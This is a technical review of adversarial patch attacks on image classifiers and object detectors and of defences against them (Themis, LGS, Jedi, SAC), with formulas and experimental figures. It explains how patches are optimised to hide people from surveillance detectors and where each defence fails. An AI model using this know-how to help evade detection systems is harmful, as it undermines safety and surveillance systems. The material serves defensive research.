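# Saliency-based and attack-specific defences against adversarial patches

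## Patch attacks and what a defence must do

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker chooses freely to change the output of a computer-vision model. It may be purely digital or a printed sticker placed in front of a camera. A patch can make a surveillance system miss a person, or make a classifier mistake a banana for a toaster, without changing the rest of the scene.

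Many defences are either saliency-based or attack-specific. A saliency-based defence measures some property of each part of the image, such as how strongly it activates the neural network, and treats every part above a cut-off (the saliency threshold) as suspicious. An attack-specific defence takes its settings or training data from particular patches that its designers already had. Both depend on advance knowledge of what patches are like, so they may fail against a patch that does not match those expectations. Other defences try to do without this knowledge, either by searching for regions that look foreign to the image or by covering parts of the image in turn without searching for the patch.

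### The attack

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the patch attack. Earlier attacks on image classifiers mostly changed every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Brown and colleagues instead replaced one part of the image completely, without trying to hide the change. In their demonstration, the image-classification network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

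A single formula covers almost every patch attack. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, use, it is

X_adv = M·P + (1 − M)·X

X is the clean image, and P is the patch on a canvas of the same size. M is the mask, a grid that is 1 at every pixel the patch covers and 0 everywhere else, and the dot means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where M is 1, the second term is zero and the patch's pixel replaces the original, which stays wherever M is 0. The full version also includes the patch's location and any rotation or scaling applied before it is pasted.

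The attacker may put any valid colour inside the mask, so the threat model (the stated limits on the attacker) mainly specifies which masks are allowed. Small masks can be enough to cause errors. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) covered 3% of the pixels in 5,000 photographs, and ResNet-50, another standard classifier, misclassified 99.9% of them. They partly blame the network's design, because each of its final local features depends on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, and so even a small patch falls within the regions of most features.

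To find P, the attacker optimises the patch while keeping the network's weights fixed. Brown and colleagues pasted a trial patch into many training images at random places, sizes and angles, and computed how each patch pixel affected the probability of the target class. They adjusted the pixels to raise the average probability and repeated the process. Because the average runs over many images, the finished patch is universal, meaning that it works on pictures the attacker has never seen. The method is a white-box attack because it needs access to the network's internals. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defending classifiers, lists a black-box attack that finds patches by reinforcement learning without such access.

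### Classifiers, detectors and the attacker's goals

Image classification gives one label to a whole picture. Object detection gives a list of bounding boxes, which are rectangles around the objects found, each with a class label and a confidence score. To decide whether a reported box matches a real object, researchers compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two equal boxes, one shifted sideways by half its width, have an IoU of one third, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5 for a match.

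The standard score for a detector is average precision (AP), which combines precision and recall. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported boxes that are correct. Lowering the confidence threshold for reporting a box raises recall and usually lowers precision. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean AP over all classes.

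Attacking an object detector requires a patch made for detectors. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to label their toaster patch as one more toaster and still recognise the other objects. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) observed much the same in *DPatch*, where Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, still recognised everything else in the scene. Faster R-CNN proposes about 20,000 regions per image, far more than a patch made for a classifier can affect. Liu and colleagues therefore trained their patch to attack the bounding boxes and class labels at once.

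An attacker may have any of three goals. A misclassification attack makes the model give a wrong label, as with the toaster. A hiding attack makes a detector miss an object, and an appearing attack makes it report one that isn't there. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds its benchmark around hiding and appearing attacks. Most tests of detector defences use hiding attacks on pedestrians, partly because most of the available printable patches were made for that purpose.

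A patch does not have to touch the object it hides. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, made one that suppresses nearly all detections in an image wherever it is placed. When they printed it and held it up to a webcam, it had less effect on distant objects. Still, a defence that inspects only the area around detected objects could miss such a patch.

### Three families of patch

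Tests of defences commonly use three families of attack: localized noise, printable patches and naturalistic patches. They differ in how much the attacker optimises for goals other than making the model fail.

A localized-noise patch looks like dense random colour. The usual example is DPatch, by Liu and colleagues. By default it is a 40-by-40-pixel square in the top left corner of the image, and a version half as wide cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.1% to 0.98%. These attacks were digital, with the patch pasted into the image file. Lee and Kolter found that the optimisation never confined the pixel values to the range that an image can hold, so the patch did not correspond to any real picture. Once they enforced the range, DPatch lowered the mAP of YOLOv3 only from 55.4% to 39.6%, whereas their own patch lowered it to 13.8%. A defence that does well against DPatch alone may therefore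 fail against stronger patches.

A printed patch has more to survive, since the printer cannot reproduce every colour and the camera sees the result at odd angles and in changing light. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed for this. They minimised a sum of three quantities:

L = α·L_nps + β·L_tv + L_obj

L_nps grows as the patch's colours move away from those a printer can produce. L_tv, the total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so keeping it low gives smooth patches. L_obj is the highest "objectness" score in the image, the detector's estimate of how likely a box is to contain any object. Thys and colleagues set the weights α and β by trial and error. During training they also rotated and rescaled the patch at random and varied its brightness and contrast.

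The result is a piece of cardboard about 40 cm square that hides the person holding it from the YOLOv2 detector. On test images with the patch pasted in, the detector found 26.5% of the people it had found before. With a patch of random noise, it still found 87.1%, so the effect does not come from covering part of the body. Attacking the "person" label instead of objectness was much less effective, and the detector still found 77.6%. The patch has to sit near the middle of the body, and it transfers poorly to detectors of a different design, such as Faster R-CNN. L_tv matters most to defenders because it suppresses some of the pixel noise that the earliest defences were designed to detect.

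Naturalistic patches resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog. In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) wanted patches that people would not notice, unlike the conspicuous older ones. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator turns a list of random numbers into a realistic image. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes the procedure. The attacker starts from random numbers, lets the generator draw a patch, pastes it into a training image and runs the detector. The attacker then uses the gradient to adjust the numbers rather than the pixels, so the patch is always a picture that the generator can draw. This leaves the attacker a good deal less freedom, but Hu and colleagues claim attack performance "competitive" with that of conspicuous patches.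 *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator, to get more varied pictures.

### Test images and scores

Six collections of images recur in the experiments:

- INRIA Person has 614 training and 288 test images of pedestrians. Thys and colleagues chose it because its full-body figures offer a consistent place for a patch.
- Pascal VOC is a detection set with 20 labelled classes.
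- MS COCO is a more varied detection set of everyday scenes, and many of the detectors under attack learned from it.
- ImageNet is a large set of photographs for classification.
- CIFAR-10 is a classification set of tiny images, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes.
- *APRICOT* (2019) is a set of 1,011 photographs of real places, each with a printed patch made to trigger a false detection of one of ten COCO classes.

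The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. It suits appearing attacks such as those in APRICOT, where one can check whether the detector reports the false object at the patch.

Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg define two further rates in *Saliuitl*. Both cover only images on which the patch has an effect. For a detector, the patch has an effect if at least one box from the clean image has no counterpart with an IoU of 0.5 or more once the patch is added. The recovery rate is the share of these attacked images for which the defence restores the clean output. The lost prediction rate is the share of the clean versions of these images for which the defence spoils the output.

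Suppose that a patch takes effect on 80 of 200 test images and that a defence restores the correct prediction on 60 of them. The recovery rate is 60/80, or 75%. The experimenter then runs the defence on the 80 originals without the patch, and it spoils the prediction on 4. The lost prediction rate is 4/80, or 5%. If only one image in a thousand carried a patch, a defence with these rates would rescue 75 images and spoil nearly 5,000 in every 100,000. Byrd Victorica and colleagues also count the damage a defence does on images like the other 120, where the patch failed even without a defence.

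"Clean output" here means the model's output before the attack, whether or not it was correct, so a defence that restores one of the model's own mistakes counts as a success. An attack counts as effective only if boxes go missing, whereas AP falls for extra boxes as well as missing ones. A score based on these criteria can therefore rank the same defences differently from AP.

### Alarm, recovery and proof

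At a minimum, a defence should provide attack detection, which means raising an alarm when an image contains a patch. This is enough for some purposes, such as alerting a guard who can then look at the screen. A self-driving car, however, still has to know where the pedestrians are, and Jing and colleagues object to alarm-only defences because the model stops being useful for as long as the attack lasts. Recovery means restoring the output that the model would have given without the patch, which Xiang and colleagues call the harder task. Many recovery methods first locate the patch and then black it out or fill it in from its surroundings, but in the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, accuracy in locating patches was a poor guide to how well the object detector worked afterwards.

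A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within a stated threat model can defeat it on a given image or object. The proof may guarantee an alarm, as in the detector defence DetectorGuard, or a recovered prediction, as in PatchGuard for classifiers. It covers every attack within the threat model, including adaptive attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence, so nobody has to guess which attacks to test. PatchGuard's threat model lets the attacker place the patch anywhere, even over the main object, but all the altered pixels must lie in one contiguous region, and the defender must have an upper limit on its size. The proof therefore does not cover a second patch elsewhere in the image. Empirical defences are not tied to these conditions, but only test results support them, not a proof.

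### What the defences take for granted

No defence can succeed against an attacker who can replace the whole image, so every defence has to make assumptions about the attack. These assumptions fall into four kinds.

A patch may leave a measurable signature. Themis, a defence for detectors, relies on dense clusters of strong activations in an early layer of the network. Jedi relies on entropy, a measure of how disordered the pixels are.

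Alternatively, a new patch may resemble known ones. *Segment and Complete* (SAC, 2021) marks a patch's pixels using a network trained on images with patches. Jing and colleagues point out that the training patches were noise-type.

The patch may also differ from the rest of the picture. PAD, a defence by Jing and colleagues, relies on the observation that an attacker makes the patch separately from the picture, so its content gives little information about its surroundings and its image quality differs from theirs.

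Finally, a defender can ignore the patch's content and assume limits on the number of patches and their geometry. ObjectSeeker divides the picture along many lines and runs the detector on the parts, assuming that some part contains enough of the object and no patch pixels. PatchCleanser uses a set of masks in a similar way to protect classifiers. Byrd Victorica and colleagues note that it needs an upper bound on the patched area.

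In practice the four kinds mix. Themis also needs a single patch of bounded size. Two later methods, SpaNN and Saliuitl, keep the activation signature but replace the fixed saliency threshold with a series of thresholds.

| Defence | Main assumption | Further conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | The patch causes dense, strong activations | One patch, with a known limit on its size | Recovery |
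| Jedi | The patch has unusually high entropy | Entropy statistics from clean images and patches | Recovery |
| SAC | The patch resembles those used in training | Training images with patches | Recovery |
| PAD | The patch is foreign to the picture in content and quality | No prior attack data, according to Jing and colleagues | Recovery |
| ObjectSeeker | Some part of the picture is free of the patch and shows enough of the object | One patch; hiding attacks only | Certified recovery |
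| SpaNN | Activation patterns change tellingly as the threshold moves | Access to an early layer of the network | Alarm |
| Saliuitl | As for SpaNN | An attack detector trained in advance | Alarm, then recovery |

Methods labelled "patch-agnostic" can differ in which of these assumptions they make. Jing and colleagues use the term for a defence that needs no knowledge of a patch's appearance, shape, size, number or location. The ObjectSeeker paper also uses it in its full title, but its defence assumes a single patch.

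## Themis: looking for dense clusters of strong activations

Themis is a defence for object detectors that process live video, for example in surveillance systems and self-driving cars. In *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) wanted it to restore the detections that a patch suppresses, fast enough to keep up with a camera. It is unrelated to the Themis in *Exploiting the Sensitivity of L2 Adversarial Examples to Erase-and-Restore* (Zuo and Zeng, 2021), which detects faint changes spread over a whole image.

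The first layer of the network slides small filters over the image and produces a feature map, a grid of numbers (activations) recording how strongly the filters respond at each position. Each position counts as one neuron. According to Han and colleagues, a patch produces a tight cluster of very strongly activated neurons, while the strongly activated neurons in a clean image are scattered. Themis relies on this difference. It searches for such clusters, covers each one in turn and compares the network's outputs.

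### Why a patch might stand out in the first layer

A patch covers only a few per cent of the picture but has to outweigh the rest. Its signal also has to pass through dozens of layers, which each mix it with signals from its surroundings. In *ScaleCert*, an earlier paper by much the same group, Han, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue that a patch must therefore cause large activations in the early layers, or its effect will fade on the way. An ordinary object doesn't need them, because the network recognises it from features that only take shape in the deeper layers.

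Searching the deeper layers would work less well. Strong responses concentrate in small regions there even when the image is clean, because deeper layers respond mainly to the parts that identify the object. Finding which deep neurons matter also requires a backward pass through the whole network, which is too slow for video.

To test the claim, Han and colleagues used 12,000 images from FLIC, a dataset of pictures of people for research on body poses. They grouped the 200 most strongly activated first-layer neurons in each image with MeanShift, a clustering algorithm that does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance. About 86% of the patched images had a single cluster, and 97% had at most two. About 80% of the clean images had more than three. The ScaleCert paper reports a similar difference on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with one cluster in about 75% of the patched images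 and more than three in over 75% of the clean ones.

These samples include many images but few patches. For the ImageNet count, Han and colleagues pasted the same patch, which they had trained to make ResNet-50 output "toaster", into all 10,000 photographs. The count therefore gives little information about smoother or more naturalistic patches.

The counts also show only that the strong neurons are close together, while Themis needs them to be densely packed as well. The first layer of ResNet-50 turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into a grid of 112 by 112 neurons, so a patch 50 pixels wide covers about 25 by 25 of them, or 625. The 200 strongest neurons could all lie inside the patch and still make up only 32% of the neurons there.

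In a second experiment, which is closer to what Themis does, Han and colleagues covered the region with the cluster and ran the detector again. The share of objects it found rose from 17.9% to 72.8% on patched images and fell only to 97.4% on clean images. Detection in a clean image seldom depends on one small region of strong activations, so covering that region does little harm.

### From strong neurons to candidate regions

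For a single image, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Find the highest activation in the first layer's feature map, and keep every neuron above β times that value, with β = 0.75. (Han and colleagues avoid picking out an exact top 200 because sorting is slow in hardware.)
2. Slide a square window over the map, one position at a time. The window is as large as the largest patch the defender expects.
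3. Mark the window as a patch candidate if more than a share θ of its neurons are strong, with θ = 0.85.
4. Where marked windows overlap by more than 30% of their area, treat them as one candidate and keep the central window.
5. Black out each remaining candidate in the original image, one at a time. Run the network on each covered version and compare the results by a vote.

Because β is a fraction of the maximum activation, the cut-off differs from image to image. If β is 0.75, a reflection elsewhere in the scene reaches an activation of 100 and the neurons over the patch reach 70, the cut-off is 75 and the whole patch falls below it.

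The size of the window matters even more. An idealised calculation, which is not from the paper by Han and colleagues, shows how the two settings interact. Suppose the defender expects patches up to 50 pixels wide, the size of the covered region in one of the paper's examples, and that every neuron over the patch is strong and no other neuron is. A 50-pixel patch fills the window. A 40-pixel patch fills 40²/50² = 1,600/2,500, or 64% of it, which is below θ, so Themis never marks or covers the region. The narrowest patch that reaches θ is 50 × √0.85, or about 46 pixels wide.

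Themis only partly covers patches above the bound. A 60×60-pixel patch fills the window and Themis marks it, but the cover hides only 2,500 of its 3,600 pixels. The remaining 31% may be enough to keep the attack working.

In practice the limits are less sharp. Strong neurons in the background can put a small patch above θ, and weak neurons inside a patch of the right size can put it below. Still, a defender who sets the bound generously to be safe makes Themis more likely to miss small patches.

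### The vote

Let L₀ be the label for the original image and L₁ to L_k the labels for the versions with candidates 1 to k covered. If all but one of the labels L₁ to L_k agree, Themis treats the candidate covered in the version with the differing label as the patch and returns that label as the recovered output. If there is only one candidate, Themis compares L₁ with L₀ and treats a difference as a sign of attack. In all other cases, it classes the image as benign and returns the majority label.

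For example, Themis might find three candidates, A, B and C, in a photograph of a banana. In the first case, A is a patch that causes the label "toaster", and B and C are harmless reflections. In the second, B is also a patch that causes "toaster", and either patch alone is enough to cause that label.

| Region covered | Label if only A is a patch | Label if A and B are patches |
|---|---|---|
| None (L₀) | toaster | toaster |
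| A (L₁) | banana | toaster |
| B (L₂) | toaster | toaster |
| C (L₃) | toaster | toaster |

With one patch, L₁ is the odd label, so Themis identifies A as the patch and returns "banana". With two patches, covering either one leaves the other active. All three covered versions give "toaster", so no label stands out, and Themis returns "toaster" and judges the image benign. The search found both patches, but the vote failed because Themis covers only one candidate at a time. Covering A and B together would have restored the label "banana".

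The vote can also fail when two weaker patches cause "toaster" only in combination. Covering either patch gives "banana", while covering C, the harmless reflection, gives "toaster". Because C's label differs from the other two, Themis follows the rule above, identifies C as the patch and returns "toaster".

When they describe the voting circuit, Han and colleagues also include L₀, the original image's label, in the comparison. This helps when there are exactly two candidates and one is a patch. The two covered versions are labelled "banana" and "toaster", which gives no majority, but the original image's "toaster" shows that "banana" is the exception. In the case of the two weak patches, adding L₀ gives two labels of each kind, so no region stands out.

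The vote can also go wrong on a clean image. If one of the candidates is the banana itself, covering it may change the label to "table" while the other covered versions still give "banana". Themis would then mistake the banana for a patch and return "table". Han and colleagues acknowledge some errors at this stage but report that they are rare in their results.

### Results on still images and video

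For the tests on single images, Han and colleagues pasted digital patches into pictures from four data sets. FLIC and LSP contain pictures of people in various poses, while MS COCO and ImageNet are the general collections described earlier. In the first three sets they placed the patch at random within the box around an object, and in ImageNet anywhere in the image. They attacked only objects or images that the model had recognised correctly, so the recognition rate without an attack would be 100%. For comparison they ran local gradient smoothing (LGS), an older defence that suppresses parts of an image where neighbouring pixels differ sharply.

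| Data set | Recognised under attack, no defence | With LGS | With Themis | Average share of the patch that Themis located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIC | 11.9% | 71.9% | 96.2% | 72% |
| LSP | 6.8% | 23.3% | 91.3% | 81% |
| MS COCO | 22.8% | 70.8% | 91.4% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 14.0% | 59.1% | 85.8% | 88% |

Themis does better than LGS on all four sets, by the widest margin on LSP. On MS COCO it located only half of the patch area on average, yet the model recognised 91.4% of the objects. Covering part of these patches was evidently often enough to stop the attack, so the leftover rim of an oversized patch seems less serious than it would from the arithmetic alone.

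The patches ranged from 33 to 130 pixels in width, which is hard to reconcile with a single fixed-size window. Under the idealised assumptions above, a 33-pixel patch would fill only about 6% of a 130-pixel window. Han and colleagues do not explain how they fitted the window to these different sizes. If they used the true size of each patch, the results depend on knowledge that a defender would not normally have.

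The test on video is closer to a real attack. It uses recordings of people walking indoors and outdoors in T-shirts with a printed patch, which folds and changes its apparent size as they move. The recordings come from a 2020 T-shirt attack study led by Kaidi Xu, who also co-authored the Themis paper. YOLOv2 found the people less than 5% of the time without a defence and more than 93.8% of the time with Themis. The mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, rose from 3–5% to 53–68%, depending on the version of Themis.

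Running the full search on every frame takes 3.3 times as long as running the detector without a defence. To save time, two versions of Themis search only one frame in ten, called a key frame. For the frames in between, they use optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. One version moves the cover along with the patch and runs the whole detector on each covered frame, processing about 36 frames per second. The other moves the cleaned feature map instead and runs only the last part of the network, processing about 59 frames per second. Both versions' detection rates stay within five percentage points of a full search on every frame. However, a patch that comes into view just after a key frame may go unnoticed for the next nine frames, or a quarter of a second at 36 frames per second.

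Han and colleagues also designed circuits for the search and the vote. Each covered version of an image is identical to the original outside the covered window, so the hardware recomputes only the window and a margin around it. This cuts the processing time for the covered versions by about 53% on average, with a hardware overhead of 1.08%. On a programmable chip, YOLOv2 with Themis ran at 22 frames per second, compared with 24 for the manufacturer's demonstration without a defence. In this test, Themis searched key frames and moved the cover in the frames between them.

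### How Themis relates to ScaleCert

A footnote in the Themis paper refers to a preliminary version at NeurIPS 2021, evidently ScaleCert. ScaleCert starts from the same observation about the first layer, but it protects image classifiers and comes with a proof that an attack will either cause an alarm or fail. The proof does not guarantee that the defence will recover the correct label.

ScaleCert retrains the network to work with only the strongest 10% to 20% of first-layer neurons and sets the others to zero. Pixels that feed only into the discarded neurons can no longer affect the output. ScaleCert then covers the remaining pixels one window at a time, using windows large enough that, for any patch up to the assumed size, at least one window hides it. Suppose that every covered version of a clean image gives the correct label. If an attacker adds a patch that changes the label, covering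 the patch restores the correct label, and ScaleCert raises an alarm because the two outputs disagree. Han and colleagues certified 60.4% of ImageNet images this way against patches covering 1% of the pixels, compared with 36.3% for the best earlier method.

Themis gives up this guarantee to run faster. It does not prune the network, and it covers only windows that pass both thresholds, so it never tries covering a patch that fails either one. ScaleCert's certified figures therefore do not apply to Themis.

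Some of the empirical figures, however, appear in both papers. In the ScaleCert experiment, patches covering 5% of the pixels lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images to 14.0%, and covering the regions that ScaleCert's algorithm located raised it to 85.8%. The Themis paper reports the same ImageNet figures, and its main figures for an attacker who knows the defence also match. The group probably reused the earlier results. If so, the ImageNet row in the table above is evidence for covering patches in general, and only the other three rows and the videos test Themis itself. Han, Hu and colleagues (2024) later published the Themis work in a journal under the same title.

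### Stated limits and inferred ones

Han and colleagues acknowledge some limits. The window has to match an upper limit on the patch size, the vote is sometimes wrong, and each additional candidate requires another run of the network. They also note that moving feature maps between frames makes the detector's boxes less precise, which lowers the mAP when the IoU threshold is strict. Their threat model excludes perturbations of the whole image.

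The Themis paper does not list the restriction to a single patch as a limitation, but it follows from the voting rule, and Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) state it explicitly in *SpaNN*. They add that the best values of thresholds such as β and θ depend on the data, the model and the attack, so Themis may need retuning on a new system. In their paper on Saliuitl, Byrd Victorica and colleagues also object that Themis has no separate alarm stage and runs its recovery procedure on every image, attacked or not.

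The same group, Byrd Victorica and colleagues, tested the central idea independently for SpaNN by building a version of Themis that only raises an alarm. It does so whenever covering at least one candidate changes the output. On a balanced set of clean ImageNet images and images with one successful patch, it was right 97.7% of the time, compared with 96.7% for SpaNN. This is strong support because the researchers were promoting a rival method, though they tried many values of β and θ and reported the best combination. When the patch had failed to change the label, accuracy fell to 59.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, because covering an ineffective patch does not change the output either. Accuracy also fell sharply on ImageNet when an image contained two or four patches.

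## Defences tuned to or trained on known patches

Themis looks for a signature inside the network, while many other defences examine the pixels. Some of these measure a property and apply a cut-off, both chosen using knowledge of earlier patches. Others use a second network trained on images with patches.

*We Can Always Catch You* (2021), a paper on detecting patches that hide objects, pairs a fast signature-based method with a slower one that needs no signatures, on the assumption that any list of signatures will be incomplete. When the slower method catches an unknown attack, designers can study it and add its signature to the fast method.

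Defences can be attack-specific to different degrees. A network trained on thousands of patches clearly depends on them, but a designer who uses no patches in training may still choose a block size to suit the patches in earlier papers.

### LGS: damping steep pixel changes

Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) is one of the oldest defences against patches, and researchers still use it for comparison. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, designed it around two attacks on image classifiers: the toaster patch of Brown and colleagues, and LaVAN, which puts a smaller square of noise away from the main object. Both attacks concentrate sharp changes between neighbouring pixels in one place. Naseer and colleagues argue that a classifier gets little useful information from such areas, so a defence can suppress them without much harm to classification.

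LGS first computes the gradient at each pixel, which measures how steeply the image changes there:

‖∇x‖ = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²)

Here x is the image, and a and b are the horizontal and vertical directions. LGS rescales the result to a value g between 0 for the flattest pixel in the image and 1 for the steepest. It then divides the map into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and sets g to zero in every block whose average g is 0.1 or less. Finally, it multiplies each pixel of the original image by 1 − λg, where λ sets the strength of the defence and λg is capped at 1.

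The method darkens pixels more than it smooths them, despite its name. With λ = 2.3, a pixel with g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its value, and any pixel with g above about 0.43 turns black.

Naseer and colleagues tested LGS on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet with the classifier Inception v3. LaVAN patches covering about 2% of the image reduced its accuracy to 11.0%, and LGS raised it to 70.9%. On clean images, LGS lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 71.1%. With a weaker setting, λ = 1.5, accuracy on clean images was 72.7%, but against patches covering 4% of the image it was only 55.7%, compared with 69.4% with the stronger setting.

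All these experiments used a cut-off of 0.1, which may not suit other images. *NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) raised it to 0.17 when testing LGS on its own images. Because g is relative to the steepest pixel in the image, one very sharp edge elsewhere can also push a patch below the cut-off, as a bright reflection can with Themis. Printable patches optimised for smoothness are an even harder case.

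Naseer and colleagues recommend using LGS as the middle stage of a three-stage defence, after an attack detector and before a classifier trained on attacked images.

### Jedi: flagging high entropy

*Jedi* (2023) measures entropy instead of gradients. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues argue that a patch must pack a lot of information into a small area, because it has to fool the model on many pictures and cannot spread across the whole image. Natural pictures are more predictable, and someone who sees part of one can often guess the rest.

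Jedi uses Shannon entropy, whose standard formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For a window of grey pixels, pᵢ is the share of pixels with grey value i, and the sum runs over all values that occur. The result is in bits. The following 8 by 8 pixel windows are invented examples.

| Window | Grey values of the 64 pixels | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | One value for all pixels | 0 bits |
| Smooth patch | 4 values, 16 pixels each | 2 bits |
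| Foliage | 8 dark values with 4 pixels each, 32 lighter values with 1 pixel each | 5 bits |
| Noise patch | 64 different values | 6 bits |

For the noise patch, every pᵢ is 1/64, so each value contributes 6/64 of a bit and the total is 6 bits. In the foliage, each of the eight dark values has a share of 1/16 and contributes 4/16 of a bit, for a total of 2 bits. The 32 lighter values contribute 6/64 of a bit each, for a total of 3 bits.

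A cut-off of 4.75 bits would flag the noise patch but also the foliage, and it would miss the smooth patch. With a cut-off of 5.5 bits, Jedi would no longer flag the foliage but would still miss the smooth patch. To catch that patch, the cut-off would have to be 2 bits or lower, and Jedi would then flag much of an ordinary picture.

A fixed cut-off also worked poorly in Tarchoun and colleagues' own tests, because scenes differ so much. They therefore compute one for each image:

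threshold = μ_clean + (w_tolerance + w_image) · σ_clean

μ_clean and σ_clean are the mean and standard deviation of the entropy of known clean images. The defender chooses the weight w_tolerance according to how cautious they want to be, and w_image adjusts the threshold to the entropy of the current image. If μ_clean is 4 bits, σ_clean is 1 bit and the two weights are 0.5 and 0.25, the threshold is 4.75 bits, as in the example. If w_image rises to 1 for a leafy scene, the threshold becomes 5.5 bits.

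Tarchoun and colleagues used patches to decide that entropy was worth measuring, but the formula contains no statistics from patches. They compared 50-by-50-pixel pieces of patches with pieces of natural images of the same size and found that the patches' mean entropy was about 30% higher, although the two ranges overlapped slightly. They also tracked a patch while an attack optimised it. The patch began as a uniform square, and its entropy soon passed the average for natural images and came close to that of random noise.

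Once Jedi has the threshold, it processes an image in four steps:

1. Slide a window over the image, compute the entropy at each position and keep only the values above the threshold.
2. Remove scattered spots, since high entropy in natural images occurs mostly along edges.
3. Pass the remaining map through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. This one turns incomplete clusters into the full outline of a patch.
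4. Fill in the outlined area from its edge inwards, using weighted averages of nearby pixels.

The third step directly uses knowledge of patches. To train the autoencoder, Tarchoun and colleagues simulated attacks and gave it masks with likely patch positions, sizes and shapes, so it learns the geometry of patches but not their colours or textures. Byrd Victorica and colleagues used the same procedure to flag an attack if the model's output changes after the filling.

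Jedi reportedly recovers up to 94% of successful attacks, but its results depend heavily on the scene. On CASIA, which contains indoor pictures of people, a printable patch lowered a YOLO detector's average precision from 91.5% to 39.6%, and Jedi raised it to 88.2%. On INRIA's outdoor pictures, the patch lowered average precision from 53.2% to 12.2%, and Jedi raised it only to 28.0%. This difference is roughly what one would expect from the foliage example.

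The evidence on naturalistic patches is mixed. Tarchoun and colleagues report recovery rates of up to 76% and conclude that patches may need high entropy even when they look natural. However, Jedi located only 38.8% of the naturalistic patches on INRIA (IoU with the predicted mask above 0.5), compared with 73.1% for LGS. The localisation range of 85.3% to 93.5% in their conclusion evidently leaves out this experiment. Tarchoun and colleagues acknowledge that the link between entropy and attack strength is empirical and still needs a theoretical proof. They also tried and failed to make effective low-entropy patches, but an attacker may find a better method.

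Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues published Z-Mask in 2023. It applies a preset standard to activations instead of pixels. Its "internal over-activation analysis" flags regions that activate both shallow and deep layers of the network too strongly. Because deep layers also respond strongly to small regions of clean images, such a defence needs a good estimate of how strong a normal response is.

### SAC: learning from generated noise patches

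A rule such as "flag high entropy" uses one hand-picked property. *Segment and Complete* (SAC) argues that a trained network can do better because it can combine many properties and learn from attacks on itself. In SAC, a segmenter marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, and a shape-completion step fills the gaps in the marked area. SAC then blacks out the completed area and passes the image to an ordinary object detector. Removing the patch can also help with distant objects, since detectors use an object's surroundings to recognise it.

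The designers trained one segmenter for MS COCO and another for xView, a collection of overhead images. For each, they generated 55,000 attacked images from the training set. Every image contained one patch of 100 by 100 pixels, optimised to make Faster R-CNN fail. The attacker could set the patch's pixels freely, and the objective did not reward smooth or natural-looking patches, so the segmenters were trained on patches that looked like noise.

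The segmenter gives each pixel a probability p of being part of a patch. The training loss is −log p for patch pixels and −log(1 − p) for all others. With natural logarithms, the loss for a patch pixel is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.3 if p is 0.1, so training strongly penalises confident misses. After training, SAC marks every pixel with p above 0.5.

In what they call self adversarial training, the designers then trained the segmenter on patches made to fool it. This training requires no object detector or object labels. It is meant to make the segmenter respond to anything "patch-like", including patches that differ from the first 55,000.

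On COCO, against an attacker who targeted the whole defence, mAP was 14.4% without any defence and 18.7% with a segmenter trained only on the ready-made images. The second round of training, self adversarial training, raised it to 40.5%, and shape completion raised it further to 44.0%.

Shape completion relies on an assumption about the patch's geometry, such as that it is a square with sides of s pixels. SAC compares every possible square of that size with the segmenter's mask. It covers every square that differs from the mask on at most γs² pixels, where γ is the tolerated error, since any of these squares could be the patch.

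For a 100-by-100 patch and γ = 0.2, SAC tolerates 2,000 wrong pixels. If the segmenter finds 9,000 of the patch's 10,000 pixels and marks nothing else, its mask has only 1,000 wrong pixels, and SAC is certain to cover the whole patch. If the segmenter finds only 7,000, the mask has 3,000 wrong pixels and the guarantee no longer holds. Even with a perfect mask, SAC covers up to 10 pixels beyond the patch on each side, because it covers every square within the tolerance, and a square shifted sideways by 10 pixels differs from the mask in exactly 2,000 pixels.

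A defender seldom knows the patch's exact size, so on COCO, SAC tries squares with sides of 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels. It begins with a small γ and raises it until at least one square passes. If none has passed when γ reaches its maximum, SAC treats the image as clean. For patches of unknown shape, it also covers everything the segmenter marked. SAC is not a certified defence, because no proof limits how many pixels the segmenter will get wrong.

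In the main experiment, on 1,000 COCO images, Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 49.0% without an attack. Attacks with 100-by-100-pixel patches reduced this to 14.4%, and SAC brought it back up to 45.0%. SAC did not lower the mAP on clean images. The test patches were new, but they had the same size and came from the same attack method as the training patches. SAC also kept the mAP above 40% against DPatch and another optimisation method, neither of which was used in training, though both also produce unconstrained noise.

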